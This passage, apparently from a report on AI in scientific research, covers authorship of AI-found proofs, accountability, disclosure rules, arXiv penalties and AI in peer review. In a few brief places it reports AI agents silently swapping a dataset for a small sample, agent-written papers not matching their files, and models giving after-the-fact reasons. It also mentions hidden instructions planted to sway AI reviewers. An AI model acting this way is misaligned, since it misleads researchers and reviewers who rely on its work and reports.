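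Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who helped write the Leiden Declaration, objected in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner. He pointed out that OpenAI had expressed "deep respect" for the declaration's signers and then contradicted its authorship clause in the next sentence. OpenAI's position also conflicts with ACM's rules, so the company would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. Harris quoted another of the declaration's authors, who called it clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit.

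Harris also describes his own side's position as political. He thinks human authorship reflects a choice about what kind of community mathematicians want, rather than following from the concept of an author. Some mathematicians would choose differently. Harris reports in Silicon Reckoner that Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, objected to the authorship clause when he explained why he had not endorsed the declaration.

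OpenAI soon faced questions about whether it had properly credited earlier work. One of the ten results limits how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. He called this research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Other mathematicians found that the key step in a second result, about groups, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and it later changed the wording. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best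 with attribution in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity more.

None of this makes the theorems less true, and a Lean proof can't reveal a missing citation. Under the Leiden Declaration, human authors are responsible for the completeness and accuracy of their citations as well as the correctness of their arguments. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

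Anthropic went a step further in December, when it posted the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem as a paper signed "Claude, Anthropic". According to a closing note, summarised in Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal model obtained the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the wording. The paper acknowledges its main source, a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem, which Claude had read nine days before finishing. So a paper signed by an AI can credit its sources properly, but this byline doesn't name a person to whom a reader could send an objection. Journal review was still pending in early December, according to Go Check Yourself.

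Two weeks before that paper appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude". People may have contributed more to that proof than to the December one, but a reader can't tell from the two bylines how much more, or whether the company followed a different convention.

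Crediting the model also doesn't settle disputes between people over whose ideas the work drew on. When OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied it.

### Does an author have to be answerable?

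Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group that includes editors of bioethics journals, say the usual argument against AI authorship is that nobody can hold an AI accountable for its work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies this argument to systems that carry out research independently. Pennock says these systems do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and also rejects calling them "scientists".

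An AI can do some of what we expect from an accountable author, such as answering questions about an analysis, rerunning it and correcting mistakes. But the AI's maker may have withdrawn it by the time a critic writes. A reader who replied to Harris also argued that accountability is meaningful only if it can affect whoever is held to account, and that it doesn't affect software running on a server.

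This is a good argument against an AI as sole author, but a weaker one against an AI as one author among several. Another of Harris's readers pointed out that ACM already makes every author responsible for all of the content, so the human authors would answer for the AI's part. ACM could then let them list the AI without asking it to take responsibility for anything.

ACM's rules contain a precedent for listing an author who can't answer for the work. An author who dies before publication can stay on the paper if the estate or next of kin agrees, even though only the colleagues can then answer questions about it. The precedent is partial, because that person met the authorship criteria while alive and did the work knowing that others might hold them responsible for it. Still, it shows that a byline can record a contribution that the person can no longer defend.

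Even if the co-author proposal is workable, the benefit would go to the company that sells the model, since a model has no career for the credit to advance. Brandon Yates, a composer who drew criticism for not declaring AI use in a physics paper, argues in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms* (2026) that companies get publicity whenever a paper names their product, even in its methods section or acknowledgements, and that the praise for finding a cure should go to the researchers who found it. This goes too far if it is taken as a case against naming tools at all, since readers need to know which model a team used in order to look for its typical faults. It is a better argument against listing a model as an author, because that adds publicity but no information that a methods section couldn't give.

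OpenAI is right that a false byline is a bad solution. Naming a person as the author of a proof they had no part in is close to gift authorship (credit someone hasn't earned), which ACM also forbids. But a paper can avoid a false byline without making the AI an author, by listing the people who answer for the work and stating beside their names that a model found the proof.

Strictly applied, the current rules could leave a correct and possibly important paper with no eligible author. Suppose an agent picks a problem, proves the theorem and writes the manuscript, and an employee reads the proof and confirms it. The agent isn't eligible because it can't take responsibility for the paper. The employee can take responsibility, but may not have made the intellectual contribution that ICMJE and ACM both require.

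A journal could create a separate role for a person who vouches for a result without claiming to have found it. Or people could do enough to become authors, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did with the 3SUM result. This takes longer, but the paper then has two authors who can explain it.

Citation is a related problem. ICMJE doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source. If mathematics journals adopted that rule, nobody could cite Claude's paper for the theorem it proves, but using the theorem without citing anything would be dishonest. One suggestion in a discussion at Silicon Reckoner is to cite the result under whatever authorship the journal that eventually publishes it gives, but that doesn't help if no journal publishes it.

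### Is directing an AI like being a senior author?

In the cases so far, an AI did nearly all the intellectual work. More often, a scientist has an idea and an AI writes it up. Hurshman and colleagues defend the scientist's claim to authorship with a thought experiment about two professors.

Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the basic thesis of a paper, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it and Charlie revises it. Smith then checks the arguments and the citations, satisfies herself that the paper adds something to the field, and signs as senior author. Professor Jones does the same with a language model instead of a postdoc, discloses the model's use, and signs as the sole author.

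Smith wrote none of the paper, but she meets all four ICMJE criteria for authorship. Jones made the same contributions, so Hurshman and colleagues conclude that if Smith is an author, Jones is too. They leave open whether the model could also be an author and whether scientists should write papers this way. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to tighten the criteria, and many senior scientists would then no longer qualify as authors of papers they have already signed.

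The argument succeeds for the case it describes, but it doesn't cover all research done with AI, because Jones supplied the thesis and checked the result closely. The people behind OpenAI's ten results didn't supply the mathematical arguments. Hsu's physics paper falls between these cases, since the main idea came from GPT-5 and Hsu recognised it as worth pursuing.

Judged by contribution, Jones may be as much an author as Smith, but she has more to do before she signs. If a critic questions a passage in Smith's paper, Smith can ask the postdoc, who remembers writing it, has signed the paper and has a reputation to protect. She can reasonably leave some of the checking to him. Jones can consult the run log, if she has kept one, and can ask the model, but its answer may be a reason made up after the fact. To be accountable for all aspects of the work, she has to do the checking that Smith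 could share.

### Signing for what nobody could check

When the rules hold people responsible for everything, some will be responsible for errors they had no real chance of finding. Whether this is fair depends a good deal on the error.

李 (2026), in *孙书军：AI可以辅助科研，学术责任必须由人承担*, reports an easy case from Sun Shujun, who heads the editorial office of a Chinese journal on virtual reality. Reviewers doubted a manuscript's references, some of which may not have existed. The author admitted writing it with ChatGPT without checking the output. He or she offered to delete the affected passages, but the journal rejected the paper. The author had no grounds for complaint, since anyone can look up a reference.

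A professor who signs the output of a Kosmos run is in a different position, because reading all the code might take months. If the professor also doesn't know how such agents tend to fail, the signature meets only half of the tracing condition. It shows that the professor accepts accountability, but not that they understand the system well enough to have prevented an error.

ACM already uses similar reasoning about ghostwriters, who write papers without appearing as authors. According to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they do not meet the criteria for authorship because they can make an article readable but cannot verify its claims. A professor who signs an agent's paper without being able to verify it has the same weakness but, unlike a ghostwriter, gets the credit and the blame.

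A person can answer for a result without reading every line of it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills more than 250,000 pages, which nobody will read. Someone who has checked its formal statement and axioms can answer for the theorem's truth, but they can't yet explain it and shouldn't sign as if they could.

Most sciences have no such checker, so an author needs access to the evidence. A rule that ICMJE added in January 2026 suits AI agents well, though it was not written with them in mind. ICMJE recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind a study. When academics work with partners outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. A journal could similarly ask which author has opened an agent's run log and whether that author could redo the main analysis.

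Pennock proposes three duties for scientists who use research agents. They should oversee and manage the agents carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and be accountable by addressing questions and concerns from other scientists and the public. Holding scientists accountable is fair only if they were able to oversee the work. When an agent system produces papers as fast as FARS did, one person doesn't have time to oversee each paper properly and should sign fewer of them.

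The first duty is harder for newcomers to a field. Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle*, observe that newcomers may not know which questions to ask or which details to check. AI makes it easy to produce a paper in an unfamiliar field, and someone who does so is especially likely to accept responsibility for work they can't judge. The obvious remedy would be a co-author who knows the field.

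Pennock leaves some possible duties for later research, including auditing how well agents perform and addressing their social, legal and environmental effects. Auditing seems hard to separate from careful oversight, because a scientist who has never measured how often an agent is wrong can't know how closely to watch it.

### Recording who did what

Even before AI, it was hard for authors in large collaborations to take "full responsibility" for a paper. Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination with more than 15,000 authors, few of whom can have checked much of it.

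Véronique Kiermer of the publisher PLOS and colleagues, including the editors of *Nature* and *JAMA*, proposed a more realistic standard in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. As the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Scholars Focus on Credit, Accountability, and Transparency in Scientific Authorship Guidelines* (2026) describes it, everyone who takes credit stays accountable for their own contribution. At least some authors must also make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, even parts they were not involved in. Kiermer's group also wants papers to describe contributions openly, and teams to have a fair process for deciding authorship and author order.

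This scheme suits a team of specialists better than ACM's demand that everyone answer for everything. But with an agent on the team, some of the work could have no one to answer for it, since the agent's contribution is nobody's "own". Suppose a statistician, a physician and an agent study the hospital drug, and the agent decides how to match patients to records. The physician handles the medical side and the statistician the model, and each may assume the other is responsible for the matching. The scheme works only if a named person takes responsibility for each piece of the agent's work.

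Robert Braun, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, proposes a framework in *Nature* that could help here. CRediT-AI records where AI has shaped human researchers' contributions, while people remain responsible for scientific claims. Braun argues that stating "AI was used" is no longer enough, according to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*. In the hospital study, an entry along these lines might read: "Data preparation: the statistician. An agent wrote the matching rules; the statistician compared 200 matches with the original records and changed one rule." A critic who doubts the matching would then know whom to ask and what that person checked.

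The two proposals are complementary, since Kiermer's group identifies who must answer for a part of the work and Braun describes what the AI did to that part. Both depend on honest reports that are more detailed than Hsu's acknowledgements. Neither record can show that the statistician understood the matching rules, but each gives colleagues a definite claim to question.

### Sharing responsibility

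Authors are not always the people who could most easily have prevented an error. Universities decide how much time staff have for checking and how many papers they need for promotion, and AI developers know about faults that users can't see. Yet authorship rules put nearly all the responsibility on the authors.

Sadeghi and colleagues want journals, funders, universities and policymakers to define standards for transparency and accountability, while individual researchers remain responsible for the rigour and validity of their results. Sun also includes institutions, funders, policymakers and publishers among those whom accountability concerns. In both accounts the institutions mainly set the standards, and they have been slow to do so. In 2024, Kiermer's group reviewed nearly 150 leading US research universities and found that nearly all had authorship guidelines, but only 42% explicitly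 linked credit with accountability.

A fairer division would make each party answer for what it could have known and changed. Suppose an agent silently replaces a large dataset with a small sample, as happened in Luo and colleagues' tests. If the developer knew about this fault and didn't warn anyone, the developer deserves much of the blame. If the developer warned users in the manual and the authors ignored the warning, the authors are to blame. If the university bought the agent, demanded twice as many papers and gave nobody time to read the logs, it deserves a share of the blame too.

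When responsibility is shared, everyone can blame someone else. ACM addresses this among co-authors by making them all responsible, though it may not hold them equally accountable, depending on the circumstances. A similar approach could extend to AI developers. The authors would answer first and correct the paper, whoever was at fault. They could then pass a complaint on to the developer, which would owe them an explanation and the records they need. Developers currently have little obligation to provide either, so authors who rely on a company's model would do well to get a written promise of both.

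When a company uses its own model to produce a result, it is developer, employer and publisher at once. If a colleague accuses a professor of misconduct, the university can investigate. But Miller's complaint about OpenAI appeared in a magazine, and a company spokesperson replied. Fournier-Facio thinks that since OpenAI now takes part in high-level research, mathematicians should hold it to the standards they have to meet themselves. Naming an employee on each paper would be a start. The Leiden Declaration also suggests that professional bodies might require outside review of AI-made results before submission. People with no product to launch would then do the search for earlier work.

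## Do disclosure rules, penalties and submission limits work?

Editors can only ask who checked an AI agent's work if they know an agent did some of it. Many journals and funders therefore want authors to disclose how they used AI. arXiv, where scientists in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, suspends authors who submit unchecked AI output and limits how many papers a person can submit. Other rules restrict how peer reviewers use AI. Most of the evidence on whether these rules work is about disclosure, and much of it is discouraging.

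### What authors have to disclose

The fourth edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) came out in October. The guidelines are not binding, and they apply existing principles of research integrity to AI instead of adding new ones. This edition adds guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals.

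In the previous edition, from May, the European Commission asked researchers to disclose "substantial" use of AI. Using it for basic editing doesn't count, but using it to interpret data, review the literature or develop hypotheses can. A disclosure could give the tool's name, version and date, explain how it affected the research, and include the prompts and output if relevant.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because better grammar rarely affects whether a result is true. But authors have to judge which side of the line they are on, and 74% of researchers in a recent survey were unclear about when to disclose AI use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*). Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in response.

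A structured form can remove some of the guesswork. Yana Suchikova and colleagues developed the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), which authors use to identify the research tasks they delegated to AI. Heidari and Mohseni propose a form on which authors state what AI did and what people did in each CRediT phase. Software could check that the form is complete, but not that it is accurate.

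A global disclosure standard may follow. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes three rounds of consultation on such a standard, with support from COPE and an international association of publishers. Under draft principles from the International Science Council (2026), authors would say how AI may have influenced their results, and disclosure requirements would distinguish minor help from AI that replaces a researcher's decisions.

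Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* objects to one such taxonomy. It argues that delegating a task to AI is a choice of method, so researchers should have to justify it as well as report it. That is right for any task that affects the result. If an agent classified ten thousand patient records, readers need to know why the team expected it to be accurate, which they can't learn from a ticked box for "data classification".

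Heidari and Mohseni disclose the AI use in their own paper in unusual detail. They name each model and its settings and describe what AI contributed to successive revisions. Heidari wrote the first two revisions after reading Claude's critiques, and Claude drafted the next two at her request. Claude also verified her initial list of 18 papers and added about 120 works, each with a synopsis. She published the list with a log of every search query and states that she checked every citation against its source.

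Readers can inspect the search log, but they can't confirm that Heidari wrote her outline without AI. The statement is long but still unclear in places. Heidari counts the decision to build the framework on a single principle as her own, then two items later lists the same idea among Claude's recommendations. Claude may have suggested it and Heidari decided to adopt it, but readers have to infer that. Claude drafted the statement from the record of their sessions.

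A useful disclosure can be short. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals should require detailed disclosures, and his own is two sentences long. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, remind him of words and help with the bibliography, and he wrote all the text himself.

### How many authors comply?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, checked 5,114 leading journals for AI policies. About 70% had one by January 2025, and nearly all of these required authors to disclose AI use. Only 27 journals banned AI use. He and Bu also used patterns of wording to estimate how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers. The amount grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

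Almost all of the policies allow AI help with writing, so this comparison doesn't show that they failed. A better test is whether authors disclose that help. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers used AI for each one that disclosed it. Two thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with policies, which is close to the share of journals that had one. So there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to disclose.

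These figures may understate compliance. He and Bu couldn't tell substantial AI writing from light polishing, which authors may not have to disclose. They counted disclosure statements only in the methods and acknowledgements, although some journals ask for them elsewhere. They also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers may predate it.

Authors seem to disclose more when a publisher asks them directly. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. They were concentrated at Elsevier, probably because it asks authors for a separate declaration. Rates were far higher at two AI conferences, although neither strictly enforced its disclosure policy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64%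 of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. One reason may be that AI researchers use AI more than other scientists, or are less embarrassed to admit it.

Disclosures can be common without being informative. The same study found one statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. The statement contained every detail the researchers were looking for, but it is unlikely to have described all 95 projects accurately.

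Journals could use software that detects AI writing to catch authors who don't disclose it, but the software makes too many mistakes. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used a detector on articles in *JAMA Network Open* and classed 11.2% as containing AI-generated text by March 2025. Few authors had disclosed any. But the detector also flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles from before AI writing tools were popular. At that error rate, nearly a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. The detector also flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model, though some of those may have contained too little AI text to count. Even a perfect detector of AI prose wouldn't show whether an AI agent had chosen the hypothesis.

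### Does honesty cost authors?

Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, cite experiments in which people thought less of writing, or trusted its author less, when they knew AI had helped. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that readers who learn that the authors used AI, but not how they checked its output, may judge the work before they can assess it. Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, adds that authors who follow the rules have to explain themselves, while dishonest authors can simply not disclose. Turner reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* doesn't require disclosures, though authors who used AI to conduct the research should describe it in their methods.

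The suspicion is unfair to someone who used AI only to correct their English. But if an agent did the analysis, readers have good reason to look harder for hidden faults, and they won't know to do so unless someone tells them.

Earp and colleagues want every paper to carry a declaration, including papers whose authors used no AI, so that declaring becomes routine. Authors could still hide their AI use, but only by making a false statement, which a journal can punish more easily than an omission.

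Earp and colleagues oppose a stricter proposal that would make authors submit all their prompts and the AI's replies. The records could run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers have no training in judging them. Dishonest authors could edit or withhold the record. Others might stop asking AI basic questions or trying out odd ideas if they knew that reviewers would read the conversation. In a study of people who shared AI accounts, some participants avoided certain topics or deleted chats because others might see them. Earp and colleagues would still require prompts when readers need them to judge or reproduce an analysis, which would cover much of what AI research agents do.

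### A record of decisions

An honest disclosure can still leave out which choices the AI influenced. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) points out that AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and argues that a decision record would let others check such choices. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded the decisions about methods that it had influenced.

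The same network has developed TRACE, an open protocol for recording AI-assisted work, including which of the AI's suggestions researchers accepted, rejected or revised. In the hospital drug study, an entry in a decision record might read: "12 March. The agent suggested excluding patients who stayed less than a day, because many of their records are incomplete. The statistician found that this would remove 9% of treated patients and 3% of the others, and rejected it. The physician agreed." In the published methods section, the researchers would probably write only that the study included all adult patients. A critic would not learn that they had considered excluding some patients, or that doing so could have changed the result.

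The record should also separate the AI's reasons from people's. *The AI Concierge* proposes this for experiments at SPring-8-II, a Japanese synchrotron, where an AI would draft records of staff decisions. Otherwise, the AI could explain a decision with a sensible reason that no person actually had.

Researchers need to write entries in the decision record as they work. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* notes that researchers who use AI informally at many stages may be unable to reconstruct afterwards what they did. Anyone can falsify a decision record, as they can a disclosure, but colleagues can compare its entries with the run log. If the log shows that an agent tried forty statistical models, the record should show who chose the one in the paper and why.

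There is no good evidence yet that keeping such records improves research, or that reviewers would read them. A record of every suggestion would also be as unwieldy as a complete set of prompts, so a group would have to record only the choices that could change the conclusion.

### arXiv's one-year suspension

Disclosures and decision records depend on the honesty of the people who write them, whereas arXiv bases its penalty on evidence in the paper itself. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's leftover note that the numbers in a table are only illustrative.

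Before a ban takes effect, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. arXiv finds suspect papers through detection software and reader complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts an offending paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

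Dietterich said that after the ban, authors would need acceptance from a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they could post a paper on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Authors can apply for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only after some kinds of suspension. It typically lifts this requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

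Invented references are still uncommon, but they are spreading quickly. The Next Web reports that researchers at Columbia University checked 126 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Some of these papers had passed peer review. We can't use the audit to judge whether arXiv's penalty works, because it ended before the penalty was announced and mostly concerns other fields.

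An invented reference is strong evidence of carelessness because anyone who had looked for the source would have found that it didn't exist. A wrong number is weaker evidence, since careful people also make mistakes. If arXiv also suspended authors for ordinary errors, it would punish honest people, and its volunteer moderators would have to redo analyses to find the errors.

It also misses most of what can go wrong with an agent's work. A paper that reports the best of forty analyses can still have real references and complete tables. Many of the agent-written papers that Zhang and colleagues audited didn't match their underlying files, and nobody could have seen this from the manuscripts alone.

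Authors can avoid a suspension by running their bibliography through a reference checker, without reading the rest of the paper any more carefully. Checking references is still worthwhile, because invented ones mislead readers. But arXiv will catch fewer careless authors as they learn to remove the obvious signs. Sigurðsson told *CERN Courier* that detection tools have a short useful life for this reason, and that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work.

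### Two papers a month

Moderators also face a growing number of papers with no obvious signs of carelessness. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, a record at the time, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

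The October figure doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month on average, so without a cap arXiv could have expected about 41,500 in October. The actual number was about 600 higher, which could easily be due to conference deadlines or chance. Nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted that month without the cap.

The total may not be the best measure either, because few researchers have three papers ready in the same month, so the cap probably affects a small minority. The cap also applies to the submitter, so co-authors can take turns. To find out whether it works, arXiv could follow people who used to submit more than two papers a month and see whether they now submit fewer, wait, or use a colleague's account. It could also check whether moderators hold back or reject a smaller share of papers. That would take at least several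 months.

One objection is that the cap treats a researcher who finishes four good papers in a month the same as someone who posts four that an agent wrote overnight. The productive researcher has to wait a month to post the last two, and a rival may publish first. Researchers who work alone are worse off than large groups, because they have no co-authors to submit for them. They may also find it harder to get the endorsement from an established author that arXiv requires of first-time submitters.

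These drawbacks are fairly small. Two papers a month is 24 a year, which is more than almost anyone working alone can write and check properly. The cap mainly hurts people who finish several papers at once, and arXiv could help them by letting unused submissions carry over to later months. Without a limit, the people who submit most take up most of the moderators' time, which also hurts newcomers waiting for a decision.

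Heidari and Mohseni want venues to limit the number of papers per author instead. Co-authors could no longer take turns, but a professor with twenty students might reach the limit through the students' papers. Some students would then have to wait or leave the professor's name off their papers.

### AI in peer review

Heidari and Mohseni want these limits because there are many AI-assisted papers and people have little time to review them. AI could save reviewers time, but most current rules forbid them to use it for the main part of the job.

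The European Research Council (ERC), a major funder, bars reviewers from uploading proposals to online AI tools because that would break confidentiality (ERC, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). Reviewers also may not ask an AI, even one running on their own computer, to assess a proposal or to summarise it so that they can avoid reading it in full. They may use AI to polish the language of a review or to look up the topic. Elsevier has a similar policy for its journals. Its reviewers may use AI to improve the wording of a report they have written, but must not share the manuscript with AI tools (Panda, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, 2026).

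The rule about summaries is almost impossible to enforce, since nobody can see what a reviewer does on their own computer. Many researchers may also disagree with rules this strict. *When disclosure rules are not enough* discusses a survey in which more than 60% rejected having AI write the first review report, but 57% accepted AI as an assistant that could, for example, answer a reviewer's questions about the manuscript. The European Commission's May guidelines advise reviewers against using AI even to help them understand the main elements of a paper. Reviewers who see nothing wrong with using AI this way are likely to do it anyway and not mention it.

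Disclosure rules don't ensure that reviewers declare their AI use or read papers closely. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) describes AI use on PREreview, a site where people publish reviews of preprints. Some reviews seem to be AI-written, but the reviewers haven't declared it. Other reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish many reviews very quickly. An editor would still want to know how closely they had read each paper. PREreview expects people to author all reviews, and it is expanding its policy while trying not to be punitive.

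The automated reviewers tested so far, such as The AI Scientist's, are too lenient to take over reviewing altogether. Authors can also hide instructions in a document to make an AI judge it more favourably, a risk that the Commission's May guidelines warn funders about.

Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (Agents4Science) is a separate venue for AI's work and requires authors to list an AI as first author. He and Bu consider it a positive experiment. Authors there have no reason to hide their use of AI, so the conference could be a good place to learn how people and agents divide the work. But these authors choose to take part, so they may not be typical of scientists who use AI in ordinary papers.

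For ordinary journals, Heidari and Mohseni propose that AI openly do mechanical work such as checking statistics, code and references. A human reviewer known to the editor would evaluate the central argument and answer for the recommendation. Editors normally know who their reviewers are already, so the important change is the accountability. An editor could call a reviewer and ask why the main result follows, or which experiment would change the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who had read only a summary would probably struggle to answer, and the editor wouldn't need to find out whether they had used AI.

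Editors are also short of time, so a journal might make such calls to only a random sample of reviewers. Some people might refuse to review if they had to defend their recommendations. Heidari and Mohseni expect the division of labour to ease the shortage of reviewers. The division should help with checking references, since reviewers evidently miss invented ones, but it will save less time on understanding the argument, which they want to leave to humans. The journal would also have to run the AI checks on its own secure system, because reviewers can't upload a confidential manuscript to a public chatbot.

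## How can a research group divide the work so that people stay in control?

Long before editors or funders receive a paper or report, the research group decides what to hand to an AI research agent and what to keep. Heidari and Mohseni offer a two-part test for these decisions, based on their view that science should give people lasting understanding and serve human ends.

A group may delegate a task to AI only if people in its field can still explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI, and will keep the skills to do so. The people accountable for the research must also still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

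A single group may find the test awkward to apply because it is about a whole community. If a hundred laboratories can do a measurement by hand, any one of them could stop without harming the field, but the field could be harmed if they all stopped for that reason. A group therefore has to ask what would happen if every similar group delegated the task too. Heidari and Mohseni's recommendations for each phase of research help by giving every group the same defaults, which a field can change if the alternative still passes the test.

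### The test in each phase

When a group chooses its question, AI can list candidate questions and hypotheses. A named researcher then picks among them, gives reasons, and can reject them all. Heidari and Mohseni also want authors to sort their references into core references, which they have read and understood, and skimmed references, which they have only consulted, perhaps with an AI's help.

AI can suggest methods too, but researchers should adopt one only when they understand it well enough to judge whether it suits the problem. For example, someone who can't program can't properly check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. Researchers can use AI to learn a method before they adopt it.

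How much of an investigation a group can delegate to AI depends on which parts of the work give researchers their understanding. In a systematic review, researchers learn mainly by synthesising the studies, so an AI can find and screen them. In ethnography, researchers learn through their relationship with the people they study, so using an AI interviewer would change the research itself.

Heidari and Mohseni allow the most delegation in validation, when authors check that their own results reproduce. Checking doesn't by itself produce new understanding, so people who already understand the work lose little by leaving it to a machine. An AI can generate thousands of test cases for a program, or trace every quotation in a paper to an interview transcript. But if an agent also did the investigation, a successful check leaves the group with a verified finding that nobody understands. An AI can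 correct a mislabelled axis by itself, but if a correction changes the result, the researchers need to know what went wrong and why the fix is right.

They allow the least delegation in interpretation, because handing it over fails both parts of the test. People form their understanding by working out what results mean, and if an AI does this for them, they can only trust its answer. Deciding what a result means for human purposes is also part of directing the research. Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to write down their own interpretation before asking an AI for others, since even a correct AI interpretation can anchor theirs. This is advice rather than a rule because nobody outside the group can see whether they did it. Authors should likewise work out their argument before an AI polishes it. In every phase, students start by doing the skill-building parts without AI.

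These recommendations assume an AI that is more accurate than people. Current AI auditors miss faults and flag sound work, so a group that delegates its checking still has to check a sample by hand. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) more strictly recommends that the lead researcher control planning, checking and acting on the results, while other people or machines carry out the work. A reasonable compromise is to delegate comparisons that have a definite answer, such as whether a number in the text matches the output file. People would still decide which checks to run and what to do when one fails. This fits the view of Lotz and Wenzel (2026) in *Research with AI Agents* that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a predefined criterion.

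### Group policies

A group also has to decide how much speed it will give up for training, rigour or security. Ntampaka and colleagues argue that no single AI policy suits every group, and describe four deliberately exaggerated types of laboratory. A High Leverage laboratory gives up some training and oversight to get the most science from limited resources. A Craftsmanship laboratory gives up efficiency to develop its people, a Trustworthiness laboratory gives up speed for rigour, and a Data Stewardship laboratory gives up convenience for security. All four accept AI help with writing, but only the High Leverage laboratory generally adopts autonomous agents. The Trustworthiness laboratory restricts them, and the other two discourage them.

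A research group can draft an AI policy by having members rate eleven priorities separately before discussing where their ratings differ. Under the policy that the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group adopted in early 2025, members must be able to answer yes to five questions before they use an AI's output. Is the method secure enough? Would they stake their professional reputation on the output? Do they have the expertise to evaluate it? Do they have the right degree of ownership of the work? Does it meet the integrity rules of the place where they will submit it? Ntampaka and colleagues add that whoever uses an AI tool should verify its output, because verification is unrewarded work that may otherwise fall mostly on junior researchers and women.

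A High Leverage laboratory could follow its own policy and still fail Heidari and Mohseni's test by giving up the training that maintains the field's skills. One such laboratory does little harm, but if it publishes more and wins more grants, others will feel pressure to copy it. Groups can reasonably meet the test in different ways, but a field can't let all of them opt out of meeting it.

### Levels of autonomy and responsibility maps

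A group can also vary how much an agent may do alone. King would base this on how well the agent has performed so far, how much uncertainty there is, whether people can reverse the action, and how serious an error would be. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a particle-physics project that worked somewhat like this. The agent built and tested the simulation workflows, but a researcher had to authorise production runs and any change to definitions the project had frozen.

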